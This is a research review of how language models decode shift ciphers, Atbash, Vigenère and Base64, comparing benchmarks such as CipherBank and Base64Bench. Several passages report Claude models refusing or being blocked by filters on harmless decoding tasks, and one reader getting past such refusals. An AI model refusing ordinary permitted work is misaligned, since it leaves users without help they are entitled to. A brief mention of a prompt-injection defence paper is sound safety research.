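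The unlikely words are stronger evidence because a model can use its knowledge of English to fill in a few missing letters in "mariner", but not in "xcbrouw". GPT-4 recovered 19 unlikely words from faulty ROT13 chains, compared with one for ROT4. It must have taken most of the information for those 19 answers from the ciphertext.

The table also shows that, in ROT13 and rot-4, the likelihood of the word made little difference to GPT-4's letter-by-letter decoding but a large difference to the step that turned the letters into a word. In ROT13, GPT-4 wrote all seven letters correctly for 16 likely words and 16 unlikely ones, but its final answers were right for 70 likely words and only 26 unlikely ones. In rot-4, the letters were right for 26 likely and 21 unlikely words, while the final answers were right for 53 likely and 8 unlikely words.

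This matters for text that doesn't look like language, such as a password. With unlikely words in rot-4, joining the letters by hand instead of using GPT-4's final answers would have given 21 correct words rather than 8. With likely words, it would have given fewer correct words than the final answers did. Prabhakar and colleagues report that, across all shifts, final answers were generally less accurate than the joined letters. In three of the four rows above, the final answers were more accurate, so the size of the repairs at rot-4 and ROT13 may not be typical.

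The written letters only partly fit the noise model. They were right less often in ROT13 than in rot-4, as the noise model predicts, but the drop was smaller than predicted. In rot-4, 26 of 100 chains were correct. If the failures came from errors at each move, each move was right about 95% of the time, and only about one ROT13 chain in 100 should have been correct. GPT-4 got 16 right. It may have memorized some ROT13 letter pairs, or errors may not build up with distance as regularly as the noise model assumes.

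### Which part of the working helps

A chain of thought might help because it gives the model more time to compute, regardless of what it writes. To test this, the researchers kept the numbered lines but replaced every decoded letter with an asterisk, so GPT-4 wrote "f -> *" and gave the word only at the end. In a second version, the prompt showed a complete worked example, then the same example with asterisks, and told GPT-4 to think of each letter without writing it down.

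In both versions, accuracy dropped to about the level of direct decoding. Extra lines helped GPT-4 only when they contained the decoded letters, which it could then read back as it composed the answer. Many of its answers were words such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Javascript", which fit the topic of the prompt but had nothing to do with the message. The result applies to models that have not been specially trained to compute without writing out the steps. The researchers cite other work in which models learned, through such training, to compute while writing meaningless filler text.

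The worked example in the prompt affected GPT-4's accuracy much less than the letters the model wrote itself. The researchers gave it one example with random letters as the answers and another that described ROT13 but used a shift of 14, and its accuracy stayed about the same with both. GPT-4 seems to have taken the layout from the example and the letter pairs from its training.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports a similar result for GPT-4o. Fifty worked pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, together covering every letter, barely improved its accuracy when it had to give only the answer. In another test, the prompt asked for a table of letter replacements followed by the result. When GPT-4o produced a table in the correct format, the replacements were always right. Its exact-match accuracy on English text was still only 0.10 at a shift of 6, 0.02 at 9 and zero at 12. Even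 with a correct table, GPT-4o had to look up each letter without writing out the lookups before its answer, much as in the asterisk test.

### English and nonsense in the 2025 benchmark

The same benchmark compares English with nonsense more directly. Its aim is to avoid contamination, which happens when test questions and their answers leak into a model's training data. Anyone can encode a new text in seconds, so a model can't have memorised all the answers. The researchers used 25 English phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 nonsense phrases, such as "olksad twuqwej", at shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Given an open-ended request to decode, GPT-4o wrote out every letter replacement without being told to, with these exact-match scores:

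| Plaintext | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English phrases | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Nonsense phrases | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The English scores fall as the shift rises, but either familiarity or difficulty could explain this, because a shift of 3 is both the most familiar of the three and the one that needs the fewest moves. The benchmark leaves out ROT13, which would help separate the two explanations because it is familiar but needs many moves. With nonsense phrases, scores are no higher for a shift of 3, although the scores differ by at most three phrases out of 25.

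The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look at a shift of 3. That could explain part of the gap between English and nonsense at that shift, where the gap is widest. But the gap is still 36 to 40 points at shifts of 6 and 9, where memorised words should be much rarer. A general tendency to produce likely text accounts for all three gaps. GPT-4o showed this tendency when it decoded "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It wrote all twelve letters of "rakibo zlmqwe" correctly, then gave its answer as "ranker zlmqwe".

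When asked to encode, GPT-4o gave only the result, without showing its steps. It scored 0.64 on English at a shift of 3 and zero at shifts of 6 and 9. The benchmark's headline figures average the decoding and encoding scores, so they understate how well GPT-4o decoded. For example, its average at a shift of 12 was 0.36, which means it scored 0.72 on decoding if it also scored zero on encoding at that shift.

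### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought hidden from users. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the original tests on it. Training the model to reason had clearly raised its scores, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely plaintexts to 92% for the most likely.

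The effect of task frequency was harder to find. On the ordinary test sentences, o1-preview did about equally well on ROT13 and rot-12. Both scores were high, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers also tested less likely plaintexts. On those, o1-preview decoded ROT13 more accurately than rot-12. It also used far more tokens on rot-12, even where its accuracy on the two shifts was nearly the same.

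A model decoding rot-12 has to decide which way to count and may check its choice, while either direction works for ROT13. This could account for part of the extra length of the rot-12 chains, which makes that length weaker evidence about the effect of frequency. In three of the other four tasks that McCoy and colleagues compared, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens.

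The researchers suggest two reasons why a reasoning model would still be biased towards likely text. The bias may arise whenever the model generates text, as it does in other language models, or when it chooses between several chains of reasoning and tends to select those that lead to plausible answers. The researchers could not test either idea because the chains were hidden.

Visible reasoning chains from other models show that decoding can be disrupted when the correct answer doesn't look like English. In the contamination-resistant benchmark, Alibaba's QwQ-32B repeatedly generated doubts about its decoded nonsense phrases for this reason and reached the 1,024-token limit without giving a final answer. Its score of zero on those phrases is therefore little evidence of whether it could decode them. DeepSeek-R1 generated the same doubt about "rakibo zlmqwe" but decoded it correctly. It then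 failed in all five attempts to encode the phrase, with small errors such as "copthz" for "coptzh". An unstable server kept the researchers from testing more phrases, and one is too few to estimate the model's accuracy.

A larger comparison comes from Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, a study of how models can write better instructions for themselves. It reused the most likely group of words from Prabhakar and colleagues, with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. The prompts asked for step-by-step working and forbade the use of code. With a plain prompt of this kind, the scores included:

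| Model | Accuracy over all 25 shifts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 93.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, got only ten of the 625 words wrong at its highest effort setting. Those errors affected at most ten of the 25 shifts, so it decoded every word correctly at 15 or more, including most of the rare shifts. The overall score doesn't show whether the errors clustered at a few shifts. However, the test had no unlikely words, which revealed the difference between o1-preview's performance on ROT13 and rot-12.

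The prompt still made a large difference. Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 44.2% to 61.4% with an instruction it had written after seeing three example questions, and the largest model in each family generally gained more on the less common shifts. Chen and colleagues think the new instructions may have led the models to wrap around the end of the alphabet. Another prompt, which asked for a strategy before the working, cut o3-mini's score at high effort to 24.6%. The researchers attribute this drop to answers in the wrong format, so a low score on this task can reflect how a program extracts the answer as well as how well the model decodes.

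### How far difficulty matters after all

The claim that accuracy follows frequency rather than difficulty holds up best for direct decoding. When GPT-4 wrote out its working, the number of moves predicted its accuracy well, except for ROT13. Writing out the steps probably lets the model use knowledge that applies to every shift, namely the order of the alphabet and the rule for moving through it. Its accuracy then depends less on having seen a particular shift and more on how reliably it carries out each step.

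Frequency and difficulty are therefore better treated as separate influences, whose weight depends on whether the model can write out its steps. Output probability is a third influence, and the most persistent in these experiments. It affected GPT-4 whether or not the model wrote out its steps, and o1-preview's accuracy still ranged from 47% on improbable outputs to 92% on probable ones. A model of that generation would struggle most with an unlikely text at a rare shift in the middle of the range, such as a password in rot-12. It might decode an ordinary English sentence at the same shift without trouble.

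In all these experiments, the prompt stated the shift. Familiarity may also affect a model that has to find the shift itself. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked small models which shift had produced random strings and found that each model favoured some shifts over others, though this measures guesses about the key, not decoding. Models that do well on shift ciphers may still struggle with other ciphers. In *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of several ciphers, models often made reasoning errors on the Vigenère cipher.

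## Benchmarks and informal trials across many ciphers

*CipherBank* requires the model to work out the cipher's rule from examples, whereas the tests described so far mostly used shift ciphers and stated the shift in the prompt. Each prompt contains three encoded messages with their plaintexts, an instruction to think step by step, and a new message to decode. The researchers applied nine ciphers to 262 plaintexts, making 2,358 problems, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the plaintext exactly, ignoring case.

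The plaintexts imitate private records, such as passport details, diagnoses and police reports. They average 134 characters and are full of names, dates and numbers. In the main test, the substitution ciphers leave digits unchanged.

The table below includes ROT13, Atbash, Vigenère and three ciphers not yet described in this report. Polybius replaces each letter with its row and column in a grid. Reverse writes the whole message backwards. ParityShift, which the researchers devised, moves a letter one place forward if its character code is even and one place back if it is odd. Each score is the percentage of messages a model decoded exactly.

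| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 83 | 60 | 73 | 38 |
| Atbash | 75 | 79 | 59 | 3 |
| Polybius | 73 | 79 | 44 | 0.4 |
| Vigenère | 2 | 7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reverse | 64 | 15 | 11 | 25 |
| ParityShift | 58 | 12 | 13 | 1 |

These model versions are from August 2024 to January 2025, so the scores are out of date. One score also looks like a mistake. The main results give o1 7% on Vigenère, but the breakdown by message length implies that it decoded only two of the 262 messages, or about 0.8%.

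### ROT13 and Atbash

GPT-4o's results fit the frequency explanation. ROT13 and Atbash are both fixed substitutions, and applying either one twice restores the original text. A person with a written table would find them equally easy to decode. GPT-4o decoded 38% of messages in ROT13, the standard cipher of online forums, but only 3% in Atbash. Fourteen of the 16 models in the results scored higher on ROT13 than on Atbash, though several scored close to zero on both.

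The two exceptions are OpenAI's reasoning models. O1 scored 60% on ROT13 and 79% on Atbash, and the smaller o1-mini scored 46% and 68%. If accuracy simply followed familiarity, both models would have scored higher on ROT13.

Most of the difference between o1's 105 errors on ROT13 and its 55 on Atbash comes from one type of error. The researchers sorted wrong answers into six types, and this one, "reasoning failure", covers answers that bear little resemblance to the message. It accounts for 46 of the ROT13 errors (44%) but only two of the Atbash errors. Excluding these, o1 made 59 errors on ROT13 and 53 on Atbash.

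The researchers suggest that reasoning models overanalyse simple problems, but o1 may have scored low on ROT13 for another reason. Its average Levenshtein similarity on ROT13 was 0.83. If its other 216 answers averaged about 0.99, as its answers on Atbash did, the 46 failures must have averaged less than 0.1. Unrelated English sentences usually score higher than that, so many of these answers were probably blank, refusals, or of a very different length from the message. In that case, o1's low score is weak evidence of how well it decodes ROT13.

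This does not explain the results for o1-mini, which had only two such failures on ROT13. Most of its ROT13 errors were closer to the correct text. It got a name wrong in 54 ROT13 messages and 26 Atbash messages, and substituted a plausible but wrong phrase in 19 ROT13 messages and six Atbash messages. A model that can partly read ROT13 at sight may decode individual letters less carefully and guess more often, but nobody has tested this on o1-mini.

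### Ciphers that a model can't have memorised

Polybius is a common puzzle cipher, but it usually has a five-by-five grid in which I and J share a cell. The researchers used a six-by-six grid to make room for digits. In their grid, 34 stands for P, whereas in the usual grid it stands for O. A model that used the usual grid would get most letters wrong, so o1 must have taken the layout from the examples to score 79%. Polybius may also be easier in one respect, because each letter has a separate pair of digits and the model doesn't have to work out the spelling of longer tokens.

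ParityShift is better evidence, since the researchers invented it for the benchmark. In the terms used here, it is an ordinary substitution cipher. It swaps b with c, d with e, and so on up to x with y, and a with z. Like Atbash, it has no separate key and undoes itself, so applying it once turns "Peter" into "Qduds" and applying it again restores "Peter".

Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 58% of ParityShift messages. The cipher had just been invented, so the model can't have seen many examples of it and must have been able to infer and apply a new rule. But all four models in the table did better on Atbash, by 67 points in o1's case. The two ciphers have the same structure and the benchmark uses the same plaintexts for both, so comparing them is the closest thing in CipherBank to a controlled test of familiarity, and the result agrees with the frequency explanation.

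### What changes when the prompt states the rule

A model can fail at ParityShift because it doesn't find the rule or because it can't apply it. The researchers ran a second test, without o1, that kept the three examples but added a description of the cipher. The table gives the percentage decoded without and then with the description.

| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
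| ROT13 | 83 → 93 | 73 → 88 | 38 → 45 |
| Atbash | 75 → 82 | 59 → 87 | 3 → 24 |
| Polybius | 73 → 78 | 44 → 73 | 0.4 → 0 |
| Vigenère | 2 → 2 | 0.4 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Reverse | 64 → 79 | 11 → 47 | 25 → 52 |
| ParityShift | 58 → 62 | 13 → 74 | 1 → 1 |

DeepSeek-R1's scores on Atbash and ParityShift were 46 points apart without a description of the rule and 12 points apart with one. The description also nearly eliminated its advantage on ROT13 over Atbash. Familiarity with a cipher therefore seems to have helped R1 mainly to recognise the rule. GPT-4o still decoded almost no ParityShift messages when given the rule, so its difficulty was in applying it.

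The researchers conclude that reasoning models benefit from the description and chat models mostly don't, but the scores only partly support this. R1's average over the nine ciphers rose from 26% to 58%, while Claude's rose only from 45% to 50%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, gained just two points, and the average for GPT-4o, a chat model, nearly doubled.

The descriptions were not always accurate. WordShift, another of the benchmark's own ciphers, moves the first three letters of each word to its end, so "Peter" becomes "erPet". The prompt described it as encoding each word with a Caesar cipher (another name for a shift cipher), which would replace the letters instead of moving them. R1's score fell from 8% to 2%, perhaps because it relied on the description more than the examples.

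The Vigenère results have a similar weakness. The printed examples use the key ACL, which gives shifts of 0, 2 and 11, and "Peter was" becomes "Pgeet wcd". In the standard cipher, the key advances only on letters, so the w of "was", as the sixth letter, should shift 11 places to h. It stays a w because CipherBank also counts the space. A model that found the right key but used the standard method would decode the first word correctly and then misalign the key. The description mentions neither the key nor the spaces. The examples contain enough information to work out both, so the models still failed at a solvable problem, but their near-zero scores don't measure skill at the standard Vigenère cipher.

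### Unlikely text, digits and length

In the earlier experiments, models decoded likely text better than unlikely text. CipherBank makes two further comparisons. For the first, the researchers took the 40 plaintexts that were most predictable to a small Llama model and altered them before encoding. "Card Number: 9876 5432 1098 7654", for example, became "Card Numbr: 9876 54-32 1098 765four". Someone who applied the rule letter by letter would do equally well on both versions. On ROT13, Claude's score fell from 93% to 51%, R1's from 84% to 34%, and that of a later version of GPT-4o from 50% to 6%. Some of the altered texts are also longer than the originals, which could account for part of the drop.

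The second comparison was between private records and familiar writing, such as quotations from Shakespeare. The same version of GPT-4o decoded 22% of the records and 78% of the familiar texts from ROT13. Judging by the percentages, each set had only about 23 texts, but a gap of 56 points is too large to attribute to chance.

Wrong answers tended to be plausible. One model decoded a police officer's entry, "Position: Sergeant, Department: Homicide", as "Position: Manager, Department: Finance". Names accounted for 79% of Claude's errors on Atbash. In one answer, "Ledia" became "Learn". The surrounding text gives a model few clues to a name, so the model is least reliable on the words that identify whom a message is about.

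Some wrong answers contained the correct information in a different format. A model that received the sentence "Ledia, an American, resides in Los Angeles" returned a list of her name, nationality and address. The researchers call this reorganisation, and it makes up 45% of R1's errors on Reverse. The prompt's three examples are also lists of this kind, which may have suggested the format. R1's score of 11% on Reverse therefore understates how much of the messages it decoded.

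Encoding digits as well as letters made the task much harder, partly because digits are hard to guess from context. Across five ciphers, Claude's average fell from 65% to 25% and GPT-4o's from 9% to zero. CipherBank's ROT13 also moves each digit forward three places, so 1 becomes 4 and 9 becomes 2, while the usual version leaves digits unchanged. The decoder has to move digits back, whereas letters can be shifted 13 places in either direction. Familiarity with ordinary ROT13 would not have helped a model with the digits and may have misled it.

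Length affected some models far more than others. The researchers compared short messages, with an average of 70 characters, and long ones, with an average of 182. O1-mini's accuracy on ROT13 fell from 64% to 32%. That is almost exactly what a constant rate of error per character would produce, since

0.64^(182/70) ≈ 0.31

Claude's accuracy on ROT13 rose from 86% to 93%. If Claude's mistakes are mostly in names, its accuracy depends more on which names a message contains than on the message's length. Across all nine ciphers, Claude averaged 48.7% on short messages and 47.9% on long ones. Both averages are higher than its overall score of 45.1%, which is impossible if all three figures come from the same answers. Differences of a few points between CipherBank's tables therefore deserve little weight.

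### Exact and partial decoding in a second benchmark

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encoded 501 texts with each of nine methods. Their texts are closer to ordinary prose than CipherBank's and include news headlines, legal and medical sentences, quotations and Shakespearean dialogue. In the basic version of the test, the model got the ciphertext without any examples or the encoding rule. It had to name the method and decode the message, explaining its steps.

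The methods include Morse code, which represents letters as dots and dashes, and Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a five-letter group of As and Bs. The second column below shows the ratio of ciphertext tokens to plaintext tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer. The other columns show exact-match accuracy and Levenshtein similarity.

| Method | Tokens, relative to plaintext | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exact | GPT-4o, exact | GPT-4o, similarity |
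|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Atbash | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Vigenère | 2.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Morse code | 6.9 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Bacon | 7.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

All the models scored close to zero on the other four methods, which were two older ciphers (Playfair and rail fence) and two modern encryption methods (RSA and AES). Failing at AES doesn't show a weakness in a language model, because nobody can in practice decrypt it without the key. The benchmark's overall averages include these methods, so Claude's average of 0.32 mainly reflects the choice of ciphers.

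GPT-4o again did much better on a familiar shift than on Atbash. The number of tokens can't be the reason, since the two ciphertexts are about equally long. A high token count doesn't rule out success either. Morse code takes nearly seven times as many tokens as plain text, but GPT-4o decoded it better than anything else in the test. Maskey and colleagues attribute this to the amount of Morse code in training data, and the failure on Bacon's cipher to its rarity combined with its length. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the scores. The researchers also limited each response to 1,536 tokens. Bacon ciphertexts averaged 760, so a model that copied out the message before decoding it would have used about half the limit on the copy.

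Many wrong answers were partly right. GPT-4o mini exactly decoded only 41% of the messages with a shift of 3, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.86 to the original text. It turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations" and got most of the remaining sentence right. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave "the answers judge to settle the dispute" for "The parties agree to settle the dispute", in an answer with a similarity of 0.86.

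A useless answer scores differently on different benchmarks. Maskey and colleagues put the score at about 0.19 for random guesses on their texts. It is higher in CipherBank because most of its ciphers leave digits, spaces and punctuation unchanged. The Vigenère key, ACL, also leaves every third character unchanged. A model that copied out the Vigenère ciphertext of CipherBank's sample sentence about Peter's passport would score about 0.6. On Vigenère, o1, R1 and GPT-4o have average similarities between 0.52 and 0.57, so their scores are not evidence of partial decoding.

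A second version of the test listed the nine possible methods and gave one worked example of each. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.90 on the shift of 3, but only from 0.12 to 0.17 on Atbash. Maskey and colleagues take the first result as a sign that GPT-4o learned the letter pairs from a single example. However, the shift example was more informative than the Atbash one, because it used the sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains all 26 letters, while the Atbash example contains 19. The new prompt also dropped the long instructions for analysing the message, which may itself have improved accuracy.

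The researchers tested OpenAI's o4-mini, the only reasoning model in this benchmark, on just the second version. It scored 0.90 on the shift of 3 and 0.88 on Atbash. Like o1 and o1-mini in CipherBank, it did not show GPT-4o's large gap between the familiar cipher and the less familiar one. It still scored only 0.03 on Vigenère, but this benchmark's Vigenère results are also doubtful. The researchers give the key as SECRETKEY, but under the usual rule this key decodes the first three letters of the worked example in their prompt as "mia" instead of "com".

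In CipherBank, models did better on Shakespeare and similar texts than on private records. But in the tests by Maskey and colleagues, exact-match accuracy was 16 points lower for GPT-4o and 9 points lower for Claude on Shakespearean dialogue than on ordinary text. These results are compatible if Shakespearean English is less predictable than modern prose but more predictable than a record full of names and numbers. Both would then fit the earlier finding that models decode probable text better.

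### Why these benchmarks can't isolate frequency

ROT13, Polybius and Reverse differ in how often they appear online, how easily a model can infer the rule from examples, how the ciphertext splits into tokens, and whether decoding means replacing letters or moving them. R1's 73% on ROT13 and 11% on Reverse could reflect any of these differences. The experiment with the 25 letter shifts changed only the key and included frequency counts, but neither benchmark has such counts for its ciphers. Counting how often Reverse appears online would be hard, because people who write words backwards rarely name the method.

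Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded 55% of the ROT13 messages in CipherBank but only 3% of the messages with a shift of 3 in the basic test by Maskey and colleagues. Both shifts are among the three most common online, so frequency alone would not predict such a gap. The CipherBank prompts included three examples of the right cipher, and the basic test had none. However, the model still scored only 4% on the shift of 3 when Maskey and colleagues gave it one example of each method. The texts, instructions and response limits also differed between the benchmarks, and the published scores aren't enough to determine which of the remaining differences caused the gap.

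A better test of frequency would compare ciphers of equal structure, on the same texts, with the rule stated. The comparison of Atbash and ParityShift comes close, and it suggests that unfamiliarity lowered R1's score by about 12 points and o1-mini's by about 23 when they were given the rule. These figures are uncertain because the description of ParityShift refers to character codes, which the model has to recall, and leaves out the swap between a and z.

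### Informal trials

People also test new models with a single message, often long before a formal benchmark includes them. In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chatbots one message in ROT13, asking whether they understood it and, if so, to call the writer Christopher (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). OpenAI's Instant 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a fast DeepSeek model answered correctly.

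Sweigart concludes that even models without deep thinking can understand a Caesar cipher. But all three models displayed some reasoning before they replied. DeepSeek's chain of thought runs to several pages. The model identifies ROT13 almost at once, then replaces the letters one at a time and checks that each group forms an English word. The message was also easy, a likely English sentence in the most familiar of the 25 shifts, so the trial doesn't show whether the same models can read ROT10.

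Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter paused the chat. Sweigart then switched to an older model, which declined to respond. Anthropic warns users in its guidance that Base64 strings and other encoded text can trigger its filters by mistake. A benchmark that marked such a response as wrong would count it as a failure to decode, even though the model had not attempted the task.

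A single success shows that a model can decode a message, since it could hardly have guessed "Christopher", but it is very little evidence of how often the model would succeed. Even a model that decodes only one message in 20 has a 5% chance of passing a single trial. To support a claim of at least 95% accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level, a model would have to decode 59 messages in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). A single failure is even less informative, because it may come from the wording of the prompt, a filter or an unlucky word. For comparison, a score of 60% on CipherBank's 262 messages has a margin of error of about six points either way from chance alone.

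One way to make a small trial more demanding is to encode shift-cipher text in Base64. For example, "fgnl", the ROT13 form of "stay", becomes "ZmdubA==" in Base64. Because "fgnl" is not a word, the model can't use its knowledge of English to correct a mistake in decoding the Base64, only in undoing the shift. Using a rare shift instead of ROT13 would also test whether the model can decode less familiar ciphers.

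Readers of *LLMs are getting better at character-level text manipulation*, an online post that covers Base64 decoding, disagreed about the value of such trials. One objected that language models are not designed for the task and should write and run a program instead. Another found the Base64 results interesting because, although training data probably contains a lot of Base64, for instance in emails and web pages, a model still has to learn to decode it.

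## Tests on random strings and rare encodings

A model could learn to read Base64 by memorizing encoded fragments from its training data along with their translations, or by learning a general rule for decoding any string. Either method would let it read an ordinary English message. To determine which method a model uses, researchers need to test it on strings that nobody has encoded before or on encodings that hardly anyone uses.

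### Why a model could recall common words

Base64 encodes text in blocks of three characters, so a word can begin at only three places in a block. *Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings* (2017) explains what this means for people who search log files for a word that may be hidden in Base64. Extra characters in front of the word change its encoding, but three of them make up a full block, and the old encoding returns. A search for three patterns therefore finds the word wherever it stands. The documentation of yara-x, a program that searches files for patterns, works through the case of "ipsum":

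| Characters before the word | Text | Base64 | Part that stays the same in any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ipsum | aXBzdW0= | aXBzdW |
| 1 | Xipsum | WGlwc3Vt | lwc3Vt |
| 2 | XXipsum | WFhpcHN1bQ== | pcHN1b |

The last column leaves out characters at the edges of the word, because they also carry bits of the neighbouring letters.

A model could therefore read much English by storing three patterns for each common word and guessing the letters at the word's edges from context. Ten thousand words would require 30,000 patterns, a small number for a model that has learned the vocabulary of many languages.

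There are about 10²³³ possible strings of 130 characters drawn from 62 letters and digits, so a new random string almost certainly wasn't in a model's training data, and the model can't decode it from memory. The model also can't use output probability to guess the text, because every character is equally likely.

Success on random strings would rule out the recall of whole words and phrases, but it would not prove that a model does the bit arithmetic. Each decoded letter depends on only two neighbouring Base64 characters. In "TWFu", for example, the M comes from T and W, the a from W and F, and the n from F and u. Two characters can combine in 64 × 64 = 4,096 ways, so a model could decode any text by memorising three tables of that size, one for each place in the block, and keeping track of its place.

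*LLMs Understand Base64*, a blog post from March 2024, argues that training should favour learning the general rule for Base64. The web contains plenty of Base64, because developers use it to embed images in pages and many tutorials print a text beside its encoding. A model can predict missing text on these pages by memorising every instance or by learning the rule, which takes much less capacity to store. As evidence, the post reports that chatbots correctly answered two questions written in Base64, one asking for 2 + 3 and the other for the capital of Finland. Both questions consist of common words, so the chatbots could have recalled memorised encodings instead of applying the rule.

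The argument also has limits, since shift ciphers have an even shorter rule, yet GPT-4 learned to decode only three of the 25 shifts directly. One difference is that Base64 has no key, so every example on the web uses the same mapping, while examples of shift ciphers are spread over 25 mappings.

### Base64Bench

*Base64Bench* (2025) tests models on 34 types of string, ranging from "Hello World" and other common phrases, through web addresses, error messages and shell commands, to access tokens and cryptographic keys made of random characters. A script generated 50 strings of each type, and each model encoded and decoded all 1,700, for a total of 3,400 samples. The models answered without written reasoning or tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting because its API doesn't let users turn reasoning off completely, but the logs contained no reasoning tokens.

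The benchmark scores answers by Levenshtein similarity. For encoding tasks, a program decodes the model's answer and then compares the result with the original string. An answer that the program can't decode scores zero.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the samples exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 got 65.8%. These figures combine encoding and decoding and average over easy and hard types, so a different mix of strings would have given different totals.

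Accepting answers with a similarity of at least 0.95 raised the scores to 91.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 89.7% for Sonnet 4. One wrong character in a string of fewer than 20 brings the similarity below 0.95, so the looser standard helped only with strings of at least 20 characters. In a string of 130 characters, it allows six errors. In the answers that gained from the looser standard, the models evidently kept their place in the blocks and got individual characters wrong. If a model had lost its place early in a long string, most of the characters that followed would have been wrong and the similarity would have been far lower.

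Small models did much worse. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters could encode some common words and hardly anything else. Other small models could handle common words and technical phrases but not random characters, as you would expect if they were recalling familiar fragments. The larger models also did best on common words, but they could handle strings that they can't have memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters and perfectly encoded 42%. *Base64Bench* concludes that these models are doing something at least partly algorithmic. That is a reasonable inference, but the benchmark didn't examine the models' internal activity, so the scores don't show whether they use bit arithmetic or the small tables described above.

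The results leave out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off Anthropic's output filters too often, even though the benchmark's imitation keys avoided the real formats. For example, the imitation access keys for Amazon's cloud service started with "OCTO" instead of the usual "AKIA". One reader later reported getting Sonnet 4.5 to complete a Base64 task, so its absence doesn't show that it lacked the ability.

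Later models may well do better. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) reports that a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters.

### How errors add up in long strings

The score of 58% on 130 random characters sounds mediocre, but it takes very high accuracy on each character to reach it. If p is the chance of getting one character right, and errors are independent of each other, then

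p¹³⁰ = 0.58, so p = 0.58^(1/130) ≈ 0.996

Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore decoded about 99.6% of characters correctly. Random guessing among the 62 letters and digits would be right 1.6% of the time. At the model's per-character accuracy, it should perfectly decode about 3.5% of 800-character strings (0.58^(800/130) ≈ 0.035), or about two in a set of 50.

The results roughly agree with the calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model that perfectly decoded any random strings of about 800 characters or more. However, one of its successes was an imitation private key of about 1,700 characters, and the calculation gives it only a 0.08% chance of decoding a given string of that length. With 50 such keys, the chance of at least one success would be about 4%. The model may have been lucky, or some strings may be easier than others, which would make long perfect answers more common than expected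 from a single average rate. The imitation keys also began with a fixed line of English words, which a model could decode more easily than random characters.

The estimate is rough because it is based on 50 strings. The margin of error on 58% is about 14 points either way, so the implied accuracy at 800 characters ranges from under 1% to about 13%. Even so, a model that almost always gets a single character right can still get almost every long key wrong.

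The same arithmetic helps to explain why encoding was harder than decoding. The model has to write more when it encodes, since 130 characters become 174 in Base64, plus two equals signs. With an error rate of 0.4% per character written, it would get about 48% of the encodings right. It actually got 42%, a difference well within chance for 50 strings. McCoy and colleagues attributed GPT-4's trouble with writing ROT13 to the improbability of the output, but here the output is improbable in both directions.

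### Base32 and Base58

If models learned to read Base64 because there is so much of it online, they should do worse on similar encodings that people use less. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this, although the paper is about stopping language models from obeying instructions planted in web pages and emails. Its method encodes the outside text to distinguish it from the user's request, so it needs encodings that a model can still work with.

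In the paper's preliminary trials, models performed worse on tasks with text in Base32 or Base58 than in Base64. The paper gives no scores for the two rarer encodings, but it does for Atbash, a shift of 3 and Base64. The table shows results for English-to-German translation, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference translation, and for mathematical word problems in several languages, scored by the percentage answered correctly. The versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are from April and May 2024.

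| Form of the text | GPT-4, translation | GPT-4, maths | GPT-4o, translation | GPT-4o, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.2 | 38.6 | 49.6 | 53.1 |
| Base64 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
| Shift of 3 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Atbash | 1.6 | 3.5 | | |

GPT-4's scores fit the frequency explanation fairly well. It translated almost as well when the text was in Base64, which takes more work to decode than a shift, but did very poorly with Atbash. GPT-4o's scores fit less well, since it solved more maths problems in the shift cipher than in Base64. A shift cipher leaves digits unchanged, which might have helped with maths, but it didn't help GPT-4.

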